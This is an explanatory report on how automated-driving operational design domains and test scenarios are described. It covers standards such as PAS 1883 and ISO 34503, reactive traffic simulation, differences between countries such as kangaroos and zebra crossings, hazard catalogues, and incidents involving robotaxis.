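Andreotti, Boyraz and Selpi (2021), in *Mathematical Definitions of Scene and Scenario for Analysis of Automated Driving Systems*, proposed a way to record what each road user has noticed. They objected that scenes built from layers limit interaction to a single instant and ignore what each road user expects the others to do. They define a scene separately for each observer, as the set of objects the observer could perceive and the positions and states the observer assigns to them. In one of their examples, a tree hides a cyclist from a driver, so the cyclist is missing from the driver's set of objects. In another, the cyclist is in plain view but the driver is inattentive, so the cyclist is in the set but has no position. The driver is unaware of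 the cyclist in both cases, but removing the tree would help only in the first. A tester could use the same notation to record whether the woman at the kerb has seen the car, but would still need a model of what she does after seeing it.

### Who stopped first

At all-way stops in much of North America, the driver who arrives first goes first. Suppose the test car and another car are waiting at stop lines on crossing roads. The test car should go if it stopped first, and wait if the other car stopped two seconds earlier. The road, the signs, the positions and the speeds are the same in both cases. With four cars waiting, the same scene could result from 4! = 24 orders of arrival, or 75 if cars can arrive at the same time.

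The layer model handles an all-way stop better than the ODD taxonomy does, because a scenario includes paths over time. The data include the order of arrival if the recording began before the first car stopped, but not if it began with everyone waiting. A tester could supply the missing order by giving each car an attribute for the time since it stopped. A tester can turn any fact about the past into an attribute of the present in this way, but someone has to know which facts will matter. For example, if the driver who arrived first has waved the test car on and is waiting for it to move, a test car given only the order of arrival will keep waiting too.

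| Fact | Traffic attributes in PAS 1883 | Six-layer description |
|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian is standing at the kerb | Type of road user only | Yes, with position and speed |
| She is about to cross | No | Not until she moves |
| She has noticed the car | No | No |
| Which car stopped first | No | Only if the scenario starts early enough |
| The other driver will go if the test car waits | No | No |

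### Leaving behaviour to the scenario

ISO places the behaviour of other road users in scenarios, not in the ODD. As a rule for writing ODDs, this makes sense. A company can promise that its shuttle runs only in daylight and below 30 km/h, because it can check both, but it cannot promise that the shuttle will meet only pedestrians who stay on the pavement. If intentions were ODD attributes, a manufacturer could exclude careless pedestrians from the ODD and argue after a collision that the car had been outside it.

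But someone then has to list the behaviours for the scenarios, and that list may be no more complete than the one it supplements. One of the more thorough attempts is a study of German motorways by Weber, Eckstein and colleagues (2022), in *Evidenzorientierte Ableitung von sicherheitsrelevanten Grundszenarien für die Fahrdomäne Bundesautobahn*. They divided driving into base scenarios of three kinds:

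- Driving states are steady relations to whatever is ahead, such as driving freely, following or approaching.
- Transitions are mostly lane changes, by the test car or by a vehicle moving into or out of the space ahead of it.
- Superimposed interactions happen alongside these, for example when another vehicle passes.

At every moment, a car is in exactly one state or transition, and any number of interactions can occur at the same time. Overtaking, for example, is a lane change to the left, a driving state during which the car passes another vehicle, and then a lane change to the right. The description therefore includes the order of events, and a few dozen building blocks can form sequences of any length.

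However, the superimposed interactions do not meet the definition of interaction given above. Weber and colleagues left out intentions, norms and values as far as possible, because driving data rarely show them. Another vehicle counts as staying alongside once it has overlapped with the test car for five seconds, and as too close at the side when it comes within 0.3 m. Two drivers can meet both criteria without ever noticing each other.

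Weber and colleagues first checked their catalogue at an online workshop, where 14 outside experts pointed out omissions, including a wrong-way driver, a vehicle swerving within its lane and traffic making way for an ambulance. They then applied the revised catalogue to highD, a collection of drone recordings of about 110,000 vehicles on motorways near Cologne. Their software found more than 600,000 base scenarios. However, the scheme allowed only one transition at a time, so it couldn't describe cases where a second car moved into the space ahead of the test car before the first had finished changing lanes. The researchers added "incomplete" lane changes to cover these cases.

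The recordings revealed a case that 14 experts had missed, so a different set of recordings would probably reveal others. Weber and colleagues accepted that nobody can know all relevant scenarios in advance once complex ones are allowed, and designed the catalogue so that others could extend it.

They also found that their definition of overtaking was too loose. A driver who pulls out, passes a truck, drops back and returns to the lane behind it has completed all three steps. They did not see this in highD, but each recording covers only a little over 400 m of road. A car driving at 120 km/h needs about 18 seconds to gain 100 m on a vehicle driving at 100 km/h, and covers 600 m in that time. Many overtaking manoeuvres would therefore begin or end outside the recorded stretch.

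### Tags and traffic rules

ISO 34504, a companion to the ODD standard, takes a lighter approach in which users tag scenarios so that others can search and sort them. A team can use the tags to find all its tests with a cyclist, for example, but a plain set of tags doesn't record the order of events. A search for "braking" and "lane change" will return both scenarios where a car brakes before changing lanes and scenarios where it changes lanes first.

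Traffic rules are another starting point. Irvine, Bruto da Costa and colleagues rewrote rules from the British Highway Code and the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic in the form "if X, you must do Y" in *Structured Natural Language for expressing Rules of the Road*. The conditions and duties use a shared vocabulary of ODD terms and behaviours. The behaviours have three levels: strategic, such as overtaking; tactical, such as changing lanes; and operational, such as reducing the throttle. A rule can also set separate duties for before, during and after a manoeuvre.

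A library built this way has a reason for each entry and gives testers a standard for judging the test car. It is less useful for deciding what other road users might do, because the rules cover little about hesitation and a driver can break a rule in many ways.

Translating rules into a structured form also changes some of their content. The Highway Code tells drivers to make sure before overtaking that other road users "are not beginning to overtake you". The structured version requires that vehicles behind are not overtaking. A driver behind who has signalled and started to edge out arguably meets the structured condition but not the original one. Irvine and colleagues kept duties to "be aware" of something but noted that nobody can verify them. They also assumed that a rule applies to a scene and typically requires immediate action. The all-way stop fits that form only if someone adds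 the order of arrival as a property.

### Scripted and reactive traffic

Even with a good list of behaviours, a simulator needs a model to determine what each road user does and when. A scripted road user follows a fixed path whatever the test car does, while a reactive one responds to it. Researchers have compared the two in nuPlan, a simulator that uses recorded drives to test planners, the part of the driving software that chooses the car's path.

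*Flow Matching-Based Autonomous Driving Planning with Advanced Interactive Behavior Modeling* (2025) describes nuPlan's two modes. In non-reactive mode, all other road users repeat their recorded movements. In reactive mode, the surrounding vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula for a car's acceleration based on its speed, the gap to the vehicle ahead and how fast that gap is closing.

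*CaRL* (2025) reports results from 1,118 simulations, scored out of 100 on collisions, progress and similar criteria. The human driver's recorded path scored 93.5 in recorded traffic but 80.3 in reactive IDM traffic. The simulator replayed the path without letting the driver respond, so the path no longer fitted once the other cars behaved differently. Diffusion Planner, which learned from recorded driving, dropped from about 90 to 83. The rule-based planner PDM-Closed hardly changed, scoring 92.84 in recorded traffic and 92.12 in reactive traffic in *MDG* (2025). A team that tested only in recorded traffic would have seen a gap of three points between these two planners, instead of the nine points seen in reactive traffic.

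IDM traffic isn't very lifelike because its cars respond only to the vehicle directly ahead. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with a learned model. The program ranks the surrounding vehicles by their distance from the test car and by differences in speed and heading. The learned model controls the highest-ranked vehicles, and the rest repeat their recorded movements. The table shows scores on a set of difficult scenarios.

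| Planner | IDM traffic | Learned traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded human path | 68.80 | 85.85 |
| PDM-Closed (rule-based) | 75.19 | 67.33 |
| PlanTF (learned) | 60.34 | 73.41 |

PDM-Closed leads the other planner by about 15 points in IDM traffic but trails it by 6 in learned traffic. The streets, weather and starting positions were the same in both tests, so an ODD taxonomy would describe them identically. Changing how the other drivers behave still moved the scores by 8 to 17 points.

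This is strong evidence that the choice of traffic model matters, but weaker evidence about which planner is better. PDM-Closed generates its candidate paths with IDM, so it may benefit from traffic that follows the same formula. The learned set-up may instead favour the recorded human path and planners that imitate such recordings, because vehicles outside the top ranks keep to their recordings.

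Peng and colleagues also compared the traffic itself in eight-second simulations. The learned traffic scored 0.987 on their measure of variety in the vehicles' paths, almost the same as the recordings (0.988) and well above IDM (0.841). The test car's collision rate was 1.45% in learned traffic, 1.53% in replayed traffic and 2.33% in IDM traffic.

These figures show that the learned traffic looks like recorded traffic, but not that its drivers react correctly. Checking their reactions would require knowing what a real driver would have done if the test car had behaved differently, which no recording contains. The problem is worst when an automated car does something human drivers rarely do, such as waiting at an all-way stop for half a minute, because the model then has little to learn from. Eight seconds would also be too short to see the outcome.

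### Changes over hours and years

Other effects of time are slower. Suppose rain falls on a motorway at a steady 5 mm/h after three dry weeks. Ten minutes in, the water has mixed with oil and dust, and the road is unusually slippery. Two hours later, the rain has washed most of this away. The rain class is "moderate" and the surface is "wet" both times, so the two descriptions are the same unless someone records the oil as contamination.

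The test car also changes during a trip. Scholtes and colleagues designed their model mainly for periods as short as a typical scenario, and participants in the motorway workshop rejected the car's state of maintenance as a factor because it is internal to the vehicle. Suppose a sensor has a range of 200 m when clean, and dirty spray reduces that range by 0.1% every 20 seconds. After two hours, the range is about 140 m. At 130 km/h on a wet road, with braking at 5 m/s² and half a second to react, the car needs 148 m to stop. A team that divides the same trip into 360 clips of 20 seconds and starts each with a clean sensor will never see the range drop below 199 m.

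New kinds of road user also appear over time. Germany allowed electric scooters on its roads in 2019, two years after Schuldt's thesis on the four-layer model. Scooters fit into the model's traffic layer, so the model doesn't need to change. But a scooter rider stands upright like a pedestrian and travels at up to 20 km/h. Software that mistakes the rider for someone walking at 5 km/h will predict a movement of 1.4 m in the next second, when the scooter may cover 5.6 m.

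Automated cars are a new kind of road user, and Weber and colleagues warned that they may get into dangerous situations that are rare or absent in existing crash data. People may also treat them differently. A pedestrian cannot look to a driver for a nod, and may learn after a few weeks that the car always stops. Traffic models trained on older recordings do not include pedestrians who have learned this.

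## Animals, road customs and infrastructure that differ by country

Traffic also differs between countries. A test library built in California may contain no zebra crossings, and one built in Sweden may contain moose but no kangaroos. The engineers who write lists of dimensions know some countries' roads better than others, and their lists reflect this.

### British roads and German signs

PAS 1883:2020 names Britain's A-roads, B-roads and "smart motorways" (those with active traffic management), and its junction categories reflect British practice even more strongly. Khastgir divided roundabouts by whether they have traffic lights, but did not do the same for the five kinds of intersection (T-junctions, staggered junctions, Y-junctions, crossroads and grade-separated junctions). An American crossroads with traffic lights therefore falls in the same class as one with an all-way stop, though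 drivers must behave quite differently at each. Users could still record the stop signs under regulatory signs, but the junction branch doesn't prompt them to.

The specification lists three satellite positioning systems, Europe's Galileo, Russia's GLONASS and America's GPS. It omits China's BeiDou, which is also global, and the regional systems of Japan and India.

The six-layer model depends partly on German rules, because Scholtes and colleagues left the meaning of signs and markings to German traffic law and the Vienna Convention. The United States is not a party to that convention. In Germany, a yellow line on the road is usually a temporary marking that overrides the white ones. In the United States, it is usually permanent and separates traffic moving in opposite directions. A user of the model would put the German line in layer 3 and the American one in layer 1, but neither layer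 has a place for the rule that drivers must follow at each line.

The French transport ministry's discussion paper *First principles for the definition of the ODD* (DGITM, 2022) describes five layers: the static surroundings, the intended manoeuvre, hazards, the system's response, and further hazards that affect the response. Layer 4 is therefore the automated car's response in the French scheme, whereas in the German one it covers everyone on the road. The ministry also compared approaches from several countries. All of them included the static surroundings, typically road geometry, but they differed on whether an ODD should include traffic rules and the behaviour of other road users.

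ISO 34503 kept the British road types, although an international standard should have fewer of these local traits. It also divides the drivable area under the same six headings as PAS 1883, in the same order (ISO, 2023). Its new option to classify signs by language helps with a sign that says "Ausfahrt", but not with markings that have no words, such as a yellow line.

### Three kinds of gap

A list from one country can fail in another because a class is missing or too coarse, or because the same object or signal has a different meaning there.

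| Gap | Example | Nearest entry in PAS 1883:2020 | What the user has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing class | BeiDou | None | Add an entry |
| Class too coarse | Kangaroo | Animals | Divide the class |
| Different meaning | Yellow line | Lane marking | Record the local rule |

A missing class is often the easiest gap to fix. Any engineer fitting a satellite receiver in Shanghai knows about BeiDou and can add it to the list. It is harder to notice that a class such as "animals" is too broad, because it is already ticked on the checklist.

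Differences in what a signal means are even harder to capture, because a description can be correct in every physical detail and still miss them. The British Highway Code tells drivers to flash their headlights only to show that they are there, but many British drivers do it to mean "after you". On a German motorway, a flash from a driver coming up quickly from behind is more likely to mean "move over". In many Indian cities, drivers routinely sound their horns to announce that they are passing, while in much of northern Europe a horn is more often a warning or a rebuke. A raised hand can be an order to stop or a thank-you.

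A tester can look for such differences by showing the same recording to experienced drivers from two countries and asking what the car should do next. If they disagree, the right action depends on the place as well as the scene, and the description needs another dimension. PAS 1883 partly covers this with its zones, which include "regions or states". A tester can enter "Queensland" there to separate two scenes that otherwise look the same, but the name gives a simulator no information about how Queensland differs.

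### How a hop changes the distance

The best-known regional failure is Volvo's difficulty detecting kangaroos. Volvo developed its large-animal detection in Sweden, where drivers hit moose about 20 times a day, according to the World Economic Forum's *Kangaroos are confusing self-driving cars* (2017). In 2015 the company sent a team to film kangaroos near Canberra because it recognized that they were smaller than moose and moved more erratically. After 18 months of study, it still could not reliably detect them on the road.

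ITS International reported that the system used the ground as a reference point for judging an animal's distance. In a simple version of this method, the software finds the lowest point of the animal in the image and assumes that it touches the road. Suppose the camera is at height *h* and the animal is at distance *d* on a flat road. If its feet are at height *z*, the line of sight past them meets the road farther away, at a distance of

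*d′* = *d* × *h* / (*h* − *z*).

With the camera 1.4 m above the ground and a kangaroo 30 m away, the estimated distance is correct when the animal is on the ground, but it rises to 60 m when the animal's feet are 0.7 m up. This fits the description by David Pickett, Volvo Australia's technical manager, who said that a kangaroo looked farther away in mid-air and then closer when it landed.

At 80 km/h, a car covers 30 m in about 1.4 seconds and 60 m in 2.7. A system that brakes only when a collision is less than 1.5 seconds away would brake for the kangaroo when it is on the ground but not when it is in mid-hop. The distance estimate also jumps by 30 m within a fraction of a second, and software that smooths out impossible movements may discard the readings.

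The missing dimension is therefore the height of the animal's feet above the road. A moose on the road nearly always has a foot on the ground, so tests with moose wouldn't have revealed that this dimension was missing. Adding "kangaroo" to the taxonomy would help only if somebody then simulated the hop, because a stationary kangaroo would test the system in the same way as a small moose.

The problem was specific to one way of measuring distance. Radar and laser scanners time the return of a signal, so an animal's leap does not distort their measurements in this way. Volvo was combining radar with a camera for its kangaroo system, but a car also has to identify the echo as coming from an animal that may jump into its path. CleanTechnica's *Can Tesla Autopilot Detect A Hopping Kangaroo?* (2021) cites a video in which Tesla's Autopilot stopped fully for a small kangaroo that had paused in the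 road. In another recent incident, Autopilot did not react. Two incidents are weak evidence of how often the system works, and in the successful case the kangaroo had stopped hopping.

### Cows, camels and cassowaries

Stray cows and dogs are the most common animals on Indian roads. *Computer Vision based Animal Collision Avoidance Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes a system evaluated mainly on these animals. One program outlines each animal in the camera image, and another finds the lane. The system sends a stop command if an animal is in the lane. It also tracks animals beside the lane and sends the command when one moves towards the lane.

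PAS 1883 and layer 4 of the urban six-layer model class dogs, cows and kangaroos alike as "animals", but a car may need to respond to each differently. If a dog runs across the road, the car can stop and wait for it to pass. A cow may lie in the lane for an hour, so the car needs some way to decide that it can drive around the cow. A kangaroo might be beside the road and facing away one second and in the lane the next, so a car that reacts only once the kangaroo moves towards the lane could react too late. For a planner, the more useful attributes are probably how fast the animal can enter the lane, how predictably it moves and how long it is likely to stay.

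Another difficulty is that developers of detection software need many labelled pictures of the local species. *Computer Vision for a Camel-Vehicle Collision Mitigation System* (2023), which concerns camels in the Gulf region, mentions researchers who built an in-car warning system for kangaroos. They lacked labelled pictures from real traffic, so they generated images with simulation software and game engines. This is a sensible way to get thousands of pictures quickly, but a simulated kangaroo moves only as its programmer specified. If the programmer had left out hopping, testing on more images from the same simulator would not have revealed the mistake.

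Roadside equipment can do some of the animal detection that a car would otherwise have to do. *Endangered Alert* (2024) presents a roadside system that detects cassowaries, large flightless birds of a threatened species, and is linked to an electronic message sign for drivers. Researchers in Queensland tested it in the field. An automated car could also use the warning if it can read the sign or receive the message by radio. Its developers would then need to include both the sign and the bird in their tests.

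### Training in one country and testing in another

Differences less conspicuous than animals, such as the size of cars, can also make a model less accurate abroad. In *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained software to locate cars in three dimensions using recordings from one place, and its accuracy dropped sharply when they tested it on recordings from another. They traced most of the loss to car size, since American cars are larger on average than German ones. A simple correction for average size recovered much of the lost accuracy.

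A benchmark can count a detected car as missed just because the software got its size wrong. Benchmarks commonly take the box that the software draws around a car and divide the volume it shares with the true box by the total volume the two cover. A car often counts as found only if this ratio is at least 0.7. Suppose the software draws a box 3.9 m long, 1.6 m wide and 1.5 m high around a car that measures 4.8 by 1.9 by 1.7 m. Even if the small box lies entirely inside the large one, the ratio is 9.4 / 15.5, or about 0.6, so the car counts as missed.

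So the scoring rule can account for part of a measured loss, and a car that brakes for the undersized box may still stop in time. The error could matter more in a tight gap, where the missing 0.9 m might be the end of the detected car that sticks out into the lane.

Neither PAS 1883 nor the six-layer model has an entry for the typical size of local cars, although the layer model can include each vehicle's dimensions. Few people would think to list car size as a difference between countries, because drivers adjust to it without noticing. It was easy to correct once the researchers had found it, but local habits of giving way have no single average that an engineer can adjust in the same way.

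### One hundred days in Queensland

A recent road test in Australia gives an idea of how such problems appear in daily driving. *We took a self‑driving car on the road for 100 days* (Zheng, 2026) describes daily use of a Tesla Model Y on Queensland roads with Full Self-Driving (FSD), software that requires a driver to supervise it. Zheng and colleagues recorded more than 500 events in which the driver had to intervene or the system showed an important limitation, and they intervened on every trip.

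Speed limits that apply only at certain times, such as those in school zones, were among the worst cases. The driver had to intervene more than 90% of the time. Once, FSD slowed to the school limit in the evening, long after the school had closed.

PAS 1883 has a class for school zones, but its main text divides signs by duration into full-time and temporary, and a school speed limit that applies for a few hours on school days is neither. The example checklist in its annex uses "part-time" instead, which does fit. A test campaign based on the main text could include hundreds of school zones and never vary the time of day or the dates of the school holidays.

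Another recurring problem was the zipper merge, in which cars from two lanes take turns where the lanes join. Once, neither FSD nor the other driver slowed down, so the supervising driver had to step in. FSD also struggled at complex roundabouts and mistook electric scooter riders for pedestrians.

This evidence shows that FSD had trouble with these features, but not that Australia caused the trouble. Zheng had no comparable American log, and schools, merges and scooters exist in the United States too. The count of 500 also mixes interventions with other limitations and comes without a distance driven, so it can't be converted into a failure rate. Zheng judged that most of the events were everyday situations, not rare ones.

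### Robotaxis in new cities

Companies that run driverless taxis have more reason to study a place before they enter it. In April, Waymo (2026) described how it prepared for London. It first tested on a closed course. Local professionals then drove its cars for tens of thousands of miles on London roads, and Waymo used this experience to train its software in a simulated London. The software began to drive on public roads only after these steps, with a specialist behind the wheel.

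According to Eastern Eye, Waymo's staff drove the cars manually for two months, partly so that the software could learn about British zebra crossings. These have flashing yellow globes on striped poles, and drivers and pedestrians often rely on eye contact there instead of a signal. Even the British taxonomy, PAS 1883, doesn't distinguish zebra crossings from other types, because it puts all pedestrian crossings in one class.

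Saswat Panigrahi, Waymo's chief product officer, told the journalist Saskia Koopman in *How do you teach a robotaxi London?* that emergency sirens differ slightly from city to city, and that solid and flashing lights "mean different things in different cities". Waymo trains with local police and emergency services for months before it launches. If the software cannot determine whether a person waving the car through a red light has the authority to do so, it can contact a remote operator. This helps with unfamiliar gestures, but not when the software misreads a gesture with high confidence, because it then has no reason to contact the operator.

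Panigrahi also said that where people prefer to be dropped off at a London pub depends on the time of day. The company learned this by observing passengers, and an ODD taxonomy would be unlikely to include it.

Waymo's other expansions start in a similar way. In Germany, the company plans to begin by mapping streets and testing with specialist drivers at the wheel (AFP, *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany*, 2026). It is due to start tests in Japan in 2027 (Moon, *Waymo and Toyota will soon start testing their robotaxis in Japan*, 2026) and plans to offer a service in Singapore by 2028 (Reuters, *Waymo to bring autonomous ride-hailing to Singapore in 2028*, 2026). In London, Uber and the British company Wayve had begun carrying passengers by September 2026, also with people behind the wheel (CBS News, *Uber robotaxis hit London's streets, but with humans still behind the wheel*,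 2026).

These companies send people to drive in a city to learn what is different about it, rather than relying on an international list. This is close to AVSC's advice to begin with actual routes. Waymo says that over 170 million miles in the United States, its cars had 92% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers. That is a strong record, but those miles included few, if any, zebra crossings.

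### Does each place need only its own list?

A developer could reply that none of this is a fault in the taxonomies. A shuttle in London doesn't need an entry for kangaroos, and developers can add one for a shuttle in Canberra. On this view, a short general list with local additions is better than a list of every animal and custom on Earth, most of which would be irrelevant to any one service.

Known differences between countries can be listed. Volvo's engineers knew that Australia had kangaroos and went there to study them. Their difficulty was technical, and a longer list would not have solved it. The British are also well known to drive on the left, and PAS 1883 has an entry for the direction of travel.

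The reply is weaker for differences that nobody has noticed. Local people can miss them because they are used to them. Zheng describes a small bridge in his neighbourhood that he had driven over many times and barely noticed. Almost every time FSD approached it, the car began weaving from side to side. If asked beforehand to list the unusual features of his neighbourhood, Zheng would probably not have mentioned the bridge. Engineers from abroad notice much that is unfamiliar but may not know which parts affect the car.

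Manual driving before a launch finds common differences more reliably than rare ones. Suppose a company drives 50,000 miles in a new city, where some local situation occurs at random once every 10,000 miles on average. The chance of missing it is e⁻⁵, or less than 1%. If the situation occurs once every 200,000 miles, the chance of missing it is e^(−0.25), or about 78%. A fleet driving 4 million miles a week, as Waymo's does in the United States, would meet the rarer situation about 20 times a week. Starting with a few cars and expanding slowly, as Panigrahi said Waymo would do in London, limits exposure while the company is still learning. Even then, somebody has to notice that a new situation is missing from the list.

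The way a country defines an ODD can make this harder. The French ministry wanted the system, or equipment outside the vehicle, to be able to observe every attribute, and noted that this excludes anything they cannot detect. That rule makes sense for a car that has to check whether it is still inside its ODD. But if engineers used the same list to plan tests, the list for a car that could not recognize kangaroos would omit them, and nobody would test that weakness. Roadside equipment like the cassowary detector could put an animal back on the list, at least for roads that have the equipment.

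Governments can also remove some differences. In evidence to a parliamentary committee in Sydney in 2016, Pickett asked for rules that matched those elsewhere, because Australia buys few of the world's cars and a unique rule might keep new technology out (NSW Parliament transcript). Zheng, whose chair is sponsored by Queensland's transport department, recommends clearer lane markings, more consistent signs and repeated speed-limit cues. These measures would probably help human drivers too, but they are slow to introduce and don't address the differences in animals.

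An easier step is to share what people have noticed. Zheng's public archive, *First-hand Reports*, gives the system, country, date, type of place and outcome for each event, and includes cases where the car drove well. A company preparing to enter Australia could read it before drawing up its own list. The company could also compare lists from two countries and investigate each entry that appears in only one, although both lists would still omit features that people in both countries take for granted.

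## Hazards found outside the lists: catalogues and incidents

Searching the videos people post online is another way to collect what they have noticed on the road, and Czarnecki did this on a large scale. His method, GOBI (a guideword- and ontology-based method for identifying and analysing road hazards), combines words to generate possible hazards, then searches for recordings of real ones.

### From word pairs to recordings

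An analyst using GOBI starts with an ontology of whatever a car might meet, including roads, road users, buildings, power lines, weather, and events such as festivals and protests. Czarnecki began with his own WISE Drive model. The analyst then combines each entity with guidewords for things that are broken, extreme, illegal or strange. Czarnecki's list has 98 guidewords, from "abandoned" to "vision restricted". Safety engineers use words like "more", "less" and "late" in a similar way to find ways an industrial process could go wrong.

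Pairing "manhole" with "exploding" gives an exploding manhole, and pairing it with "unsecured" gives an open hole that a wheel can drop into. The analyst discards pairs that make no sense, such as a fatigued manhole, or that are irrelevant to the ODD.

For each remaining hazard, the analyst works out the causes, effects and right response. Manholes, for example, can explode when gas builds up underground, such as from smouldering cable insulation. The cover can fly tens of metres into the air and land on traffic. Smoke sometimes comes out of the vents for minutes beforehand, so a car should keep away from a smoking manhole. Few drivers ever see such an explosion, but New York's fire department sent crews to nearly 4,000 of them between 2009 and 2018, about one a day.

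The analyst then searches for public recordings of the hazard, checks that they are genuine (against news reports, for instance) and labels what happens in them. The search often turns up unexpected hazards. These are added to the ontology, sometimes with a new guideword, and annotators may have to revise their earlier labels.

### What the recordings added

Czarnecki's catalogue contains 347 hazardous conditions, illustrated by 893 videos and 344 images. Only about 100 of the conditions came from the first round of combining words, although he had a detailed ontology and used GPT-4 and GPT-5 to suggest candidates. He identified the other 250 or so as he found and studied recordings.

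This is good evidence that careful deduction misses a lot, but the ratio probably exaggerates how much. The published list doesn't separate the two groups, so some later entries may only subdivide earlier ones. It also has near-duplicates, such as "passing on shoulder" and "overtaking on shoulder". A single clip from Ontario, in which a truck bursts a tyre and veers towards oncoming traffic, has eleven hazard labels within four seconds. Another analyst could have listed half or twice as many conditions from the same recordings.

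Czarnecki didn't measure how much coarser the ODD standards are than his own ontology, but comparing his catalogue with PAS 1883 supports his criticism in places. The catalogue has eleven conditions involving manholes and twelve involving aircraft, balloons and other things from the sky, while PAS 1883 mentions neither manholes nor aircraft. PAS 1883 is more detailed on weather. It has thirteen classes of wind, while the catalogue has only "strong wind" and "tornado" and gives no speeds. A tester could learn from the catalogue that wind can overturn a vehicle on a bridge, but would need something like PAS 1883 to decide which wind speeds to simulate.

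People share videos of things that surprise them, so online collections contain far more strange events than ordinary test drives do. Czarnecki rightly counts this as an advantage for finding hazards, but the same bias makes the collection useless for estimating how common each hazard is. Videos of people riding on the outside of cars are easy to find, while hardly anyone has filmed an earthquake from a car on a bridge.

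Some hazards also look unremarkable on video or don't appear on it at all. For example, a car that hesitates because its map is out of date looks like any other slow car. Most of the recordings come from the United States and Canada, usually from a single camera, and involve human drivers. The catalogue includes pedestrians who play pranks on automated cars, but little else that only an automated car would face.

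### A list from earlier projects

Philip Koopman and Frank Fratrik's *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?* (2019) draws on their work on various automated vehicle projects. It appeared nineteen months before PAS 1883 and has a wider scope. Its four parts list operating conditions, the objects and events a car must detect, the car's own manoeuvres, and faults.

PAS 1883 lacks many of these items. Some, such as bald tyres or a pedestrian who attacks the car, don't belong in a description of operating conditions. But an ODD could well include downed power lines, landslides, washed-out bridges, low-flying aircraft, parades, funeral processions, and lanes whose direction changes with the time of day, and PAS 1883 has no class for any of them. It also omits local signalling customs and the age of the map data.

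People who direct traffic are another omission. Koopman and Fratrik listed commands from police officers and from civilians who step in to direct traffic, but PAS 1883 mentions only police vehicles. In November 2026, more than seven years after Koopman and Fratrik's list was published, Waymo recalled its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles because they did not always stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

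Koopman and Fratrik called their own list "almost certainly incomplete". When Koopman posted parts of it on his blog, as *Event Detection Considerations for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), he asked readers whether anything was missing. Fire hoses were missing, for example. Koopman and Fratrik had a more modest goal than completeness: they wanted to keep companies from being surprised by things that other companies already knew about.

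Koopman and Fratrik were more worried about combinations. With 50 items in each of the four parts, there would be 50⁴, or 6.25 million, ways to pick one item from each. In principle, a developer has to handle each combination or exclude it from the car's operation. They warned that a combination can be dangerous even when engineers have dealt with each factor in it separately. They were also wary of dismissing combinations as unlikely, because unlikely events often happen to some vehicle in a large fleet.

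GOBI has the same difficulty because it joins one guideword to one entity. "Raised" and "dump truck" produce a truck driving with its bucket up, which becomes much more dangerous if a low bridge is ahead. The catalogue includes a tall vehicle approaching a low structure, but someone had to think of the bridge or see it in a video.

### Six failures in service

When a car in service makes a mistake, the list used for testing may have had no entry for the condition, or an entry that was too coarse. The entry may have been adequate, but the tests may not have covered the value or combination that occurred. Or the car may have failed even though the condition was listed and understood. Companies rarely publish their internal lists, so the comparison below uses PAS 1883 and the companies' own accounts.

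**Fire hoses and power lines.** Robotaxis have encountered fire hoses like the one in the earlier small-ODD example. Czarnecki cites a January 2023 case in San Francisco in which a fire crew broke a Cruise robotaxi's window to keep it off their hoses. The Hustle's *Where there’s smoke, there’s an autonomous vehicle blocking a fire*, which summarizes *Los Angeles Times* reporting, describes robotaxis that drove through emergency tape into downed wires and parked on a hose at a fire. PAS 1883 has no class for hoses or wires. The companies didn't explain the behaviour, so it isn't clear whether their engineers had overlooked these objects or the cars had failed to detect them.

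Similar reports continue. In December 2025, a Waymo drove past road flares into a street that firefighters had closed (KABC, 2025, *Waymo car drives into active fire scene in Hollywood*). But not every such report concerns the software. When a car reported as driverless entered a fire scene in San Antonio in March 2026, police ticketed the person behind the wheel, and Waymo blamed human error (Nicol, 2026, *Driverless Vehicle Enters Incident Scene in San Antonio*).

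**School buses.** In Texas, as in much of the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights to pick up or drop off children. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove on too early. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, the software had a feature for keeping out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. An update released in August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After the update, it sometimes treated a car waiting for a bus as blocking the bus, and moved the car.

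PAS 1883 would have been little help here, because it puts ambulances and police vehicles in one class of "special vehicles" and doesn't mention school buses. A driver should usually make way for an ambulance but stop and wait for a loading school bus. Waymo had a more detailed list, and its cars recognized school buses, but their rules for school buses conflicted. A simulation that ended when the car stopped would have recorded a pass.

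Waymo updated the cars in November 2025 and reported no collisions, but the violations continued. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a case from January. The car stopped for a bus in Austin and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally. By November 2026, NHTSA was investigating whether the update had worked, and most of the incidents reported to the agency had happened after it (The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*).

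**Dark traffic lights.** On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But the cars sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker before going. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion.

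The backlog can grow quickly. Suppose remote staff can answer 100 requests a minute. A small outage that produces 60 a minute causes almost no wait, but if 150 a minute arrive, the queue grows by 50 every minute. After 20 minutes, a new request waits ten minutes behind 1,000 others. Testing one car at thousands of dark junctions would never reveal this delay, because it depends on the rest of the fleet. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, which is hard to sort out if a company manages each car separately.

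PAS 1883 doesn't distinguish a working traffic light from a dark one, and it has no attribute for the workload of remote staff. Waymo knew about both, since its procedure had worked in smaller outages, but the number of simultaneous requests was outside the range it had experienced.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected that the water might be too deep to cross, and slowed down but still drove in. The flood swept it away (The Washington Times, 2026). PAS 1883 lists flooded roads and standing water, but separates them by cause (overloaded drains or a dip in the road) rather than by depth, which matters more to a car. Classifying floods by depth would not have helped here, because the car had already detected the possible danger.

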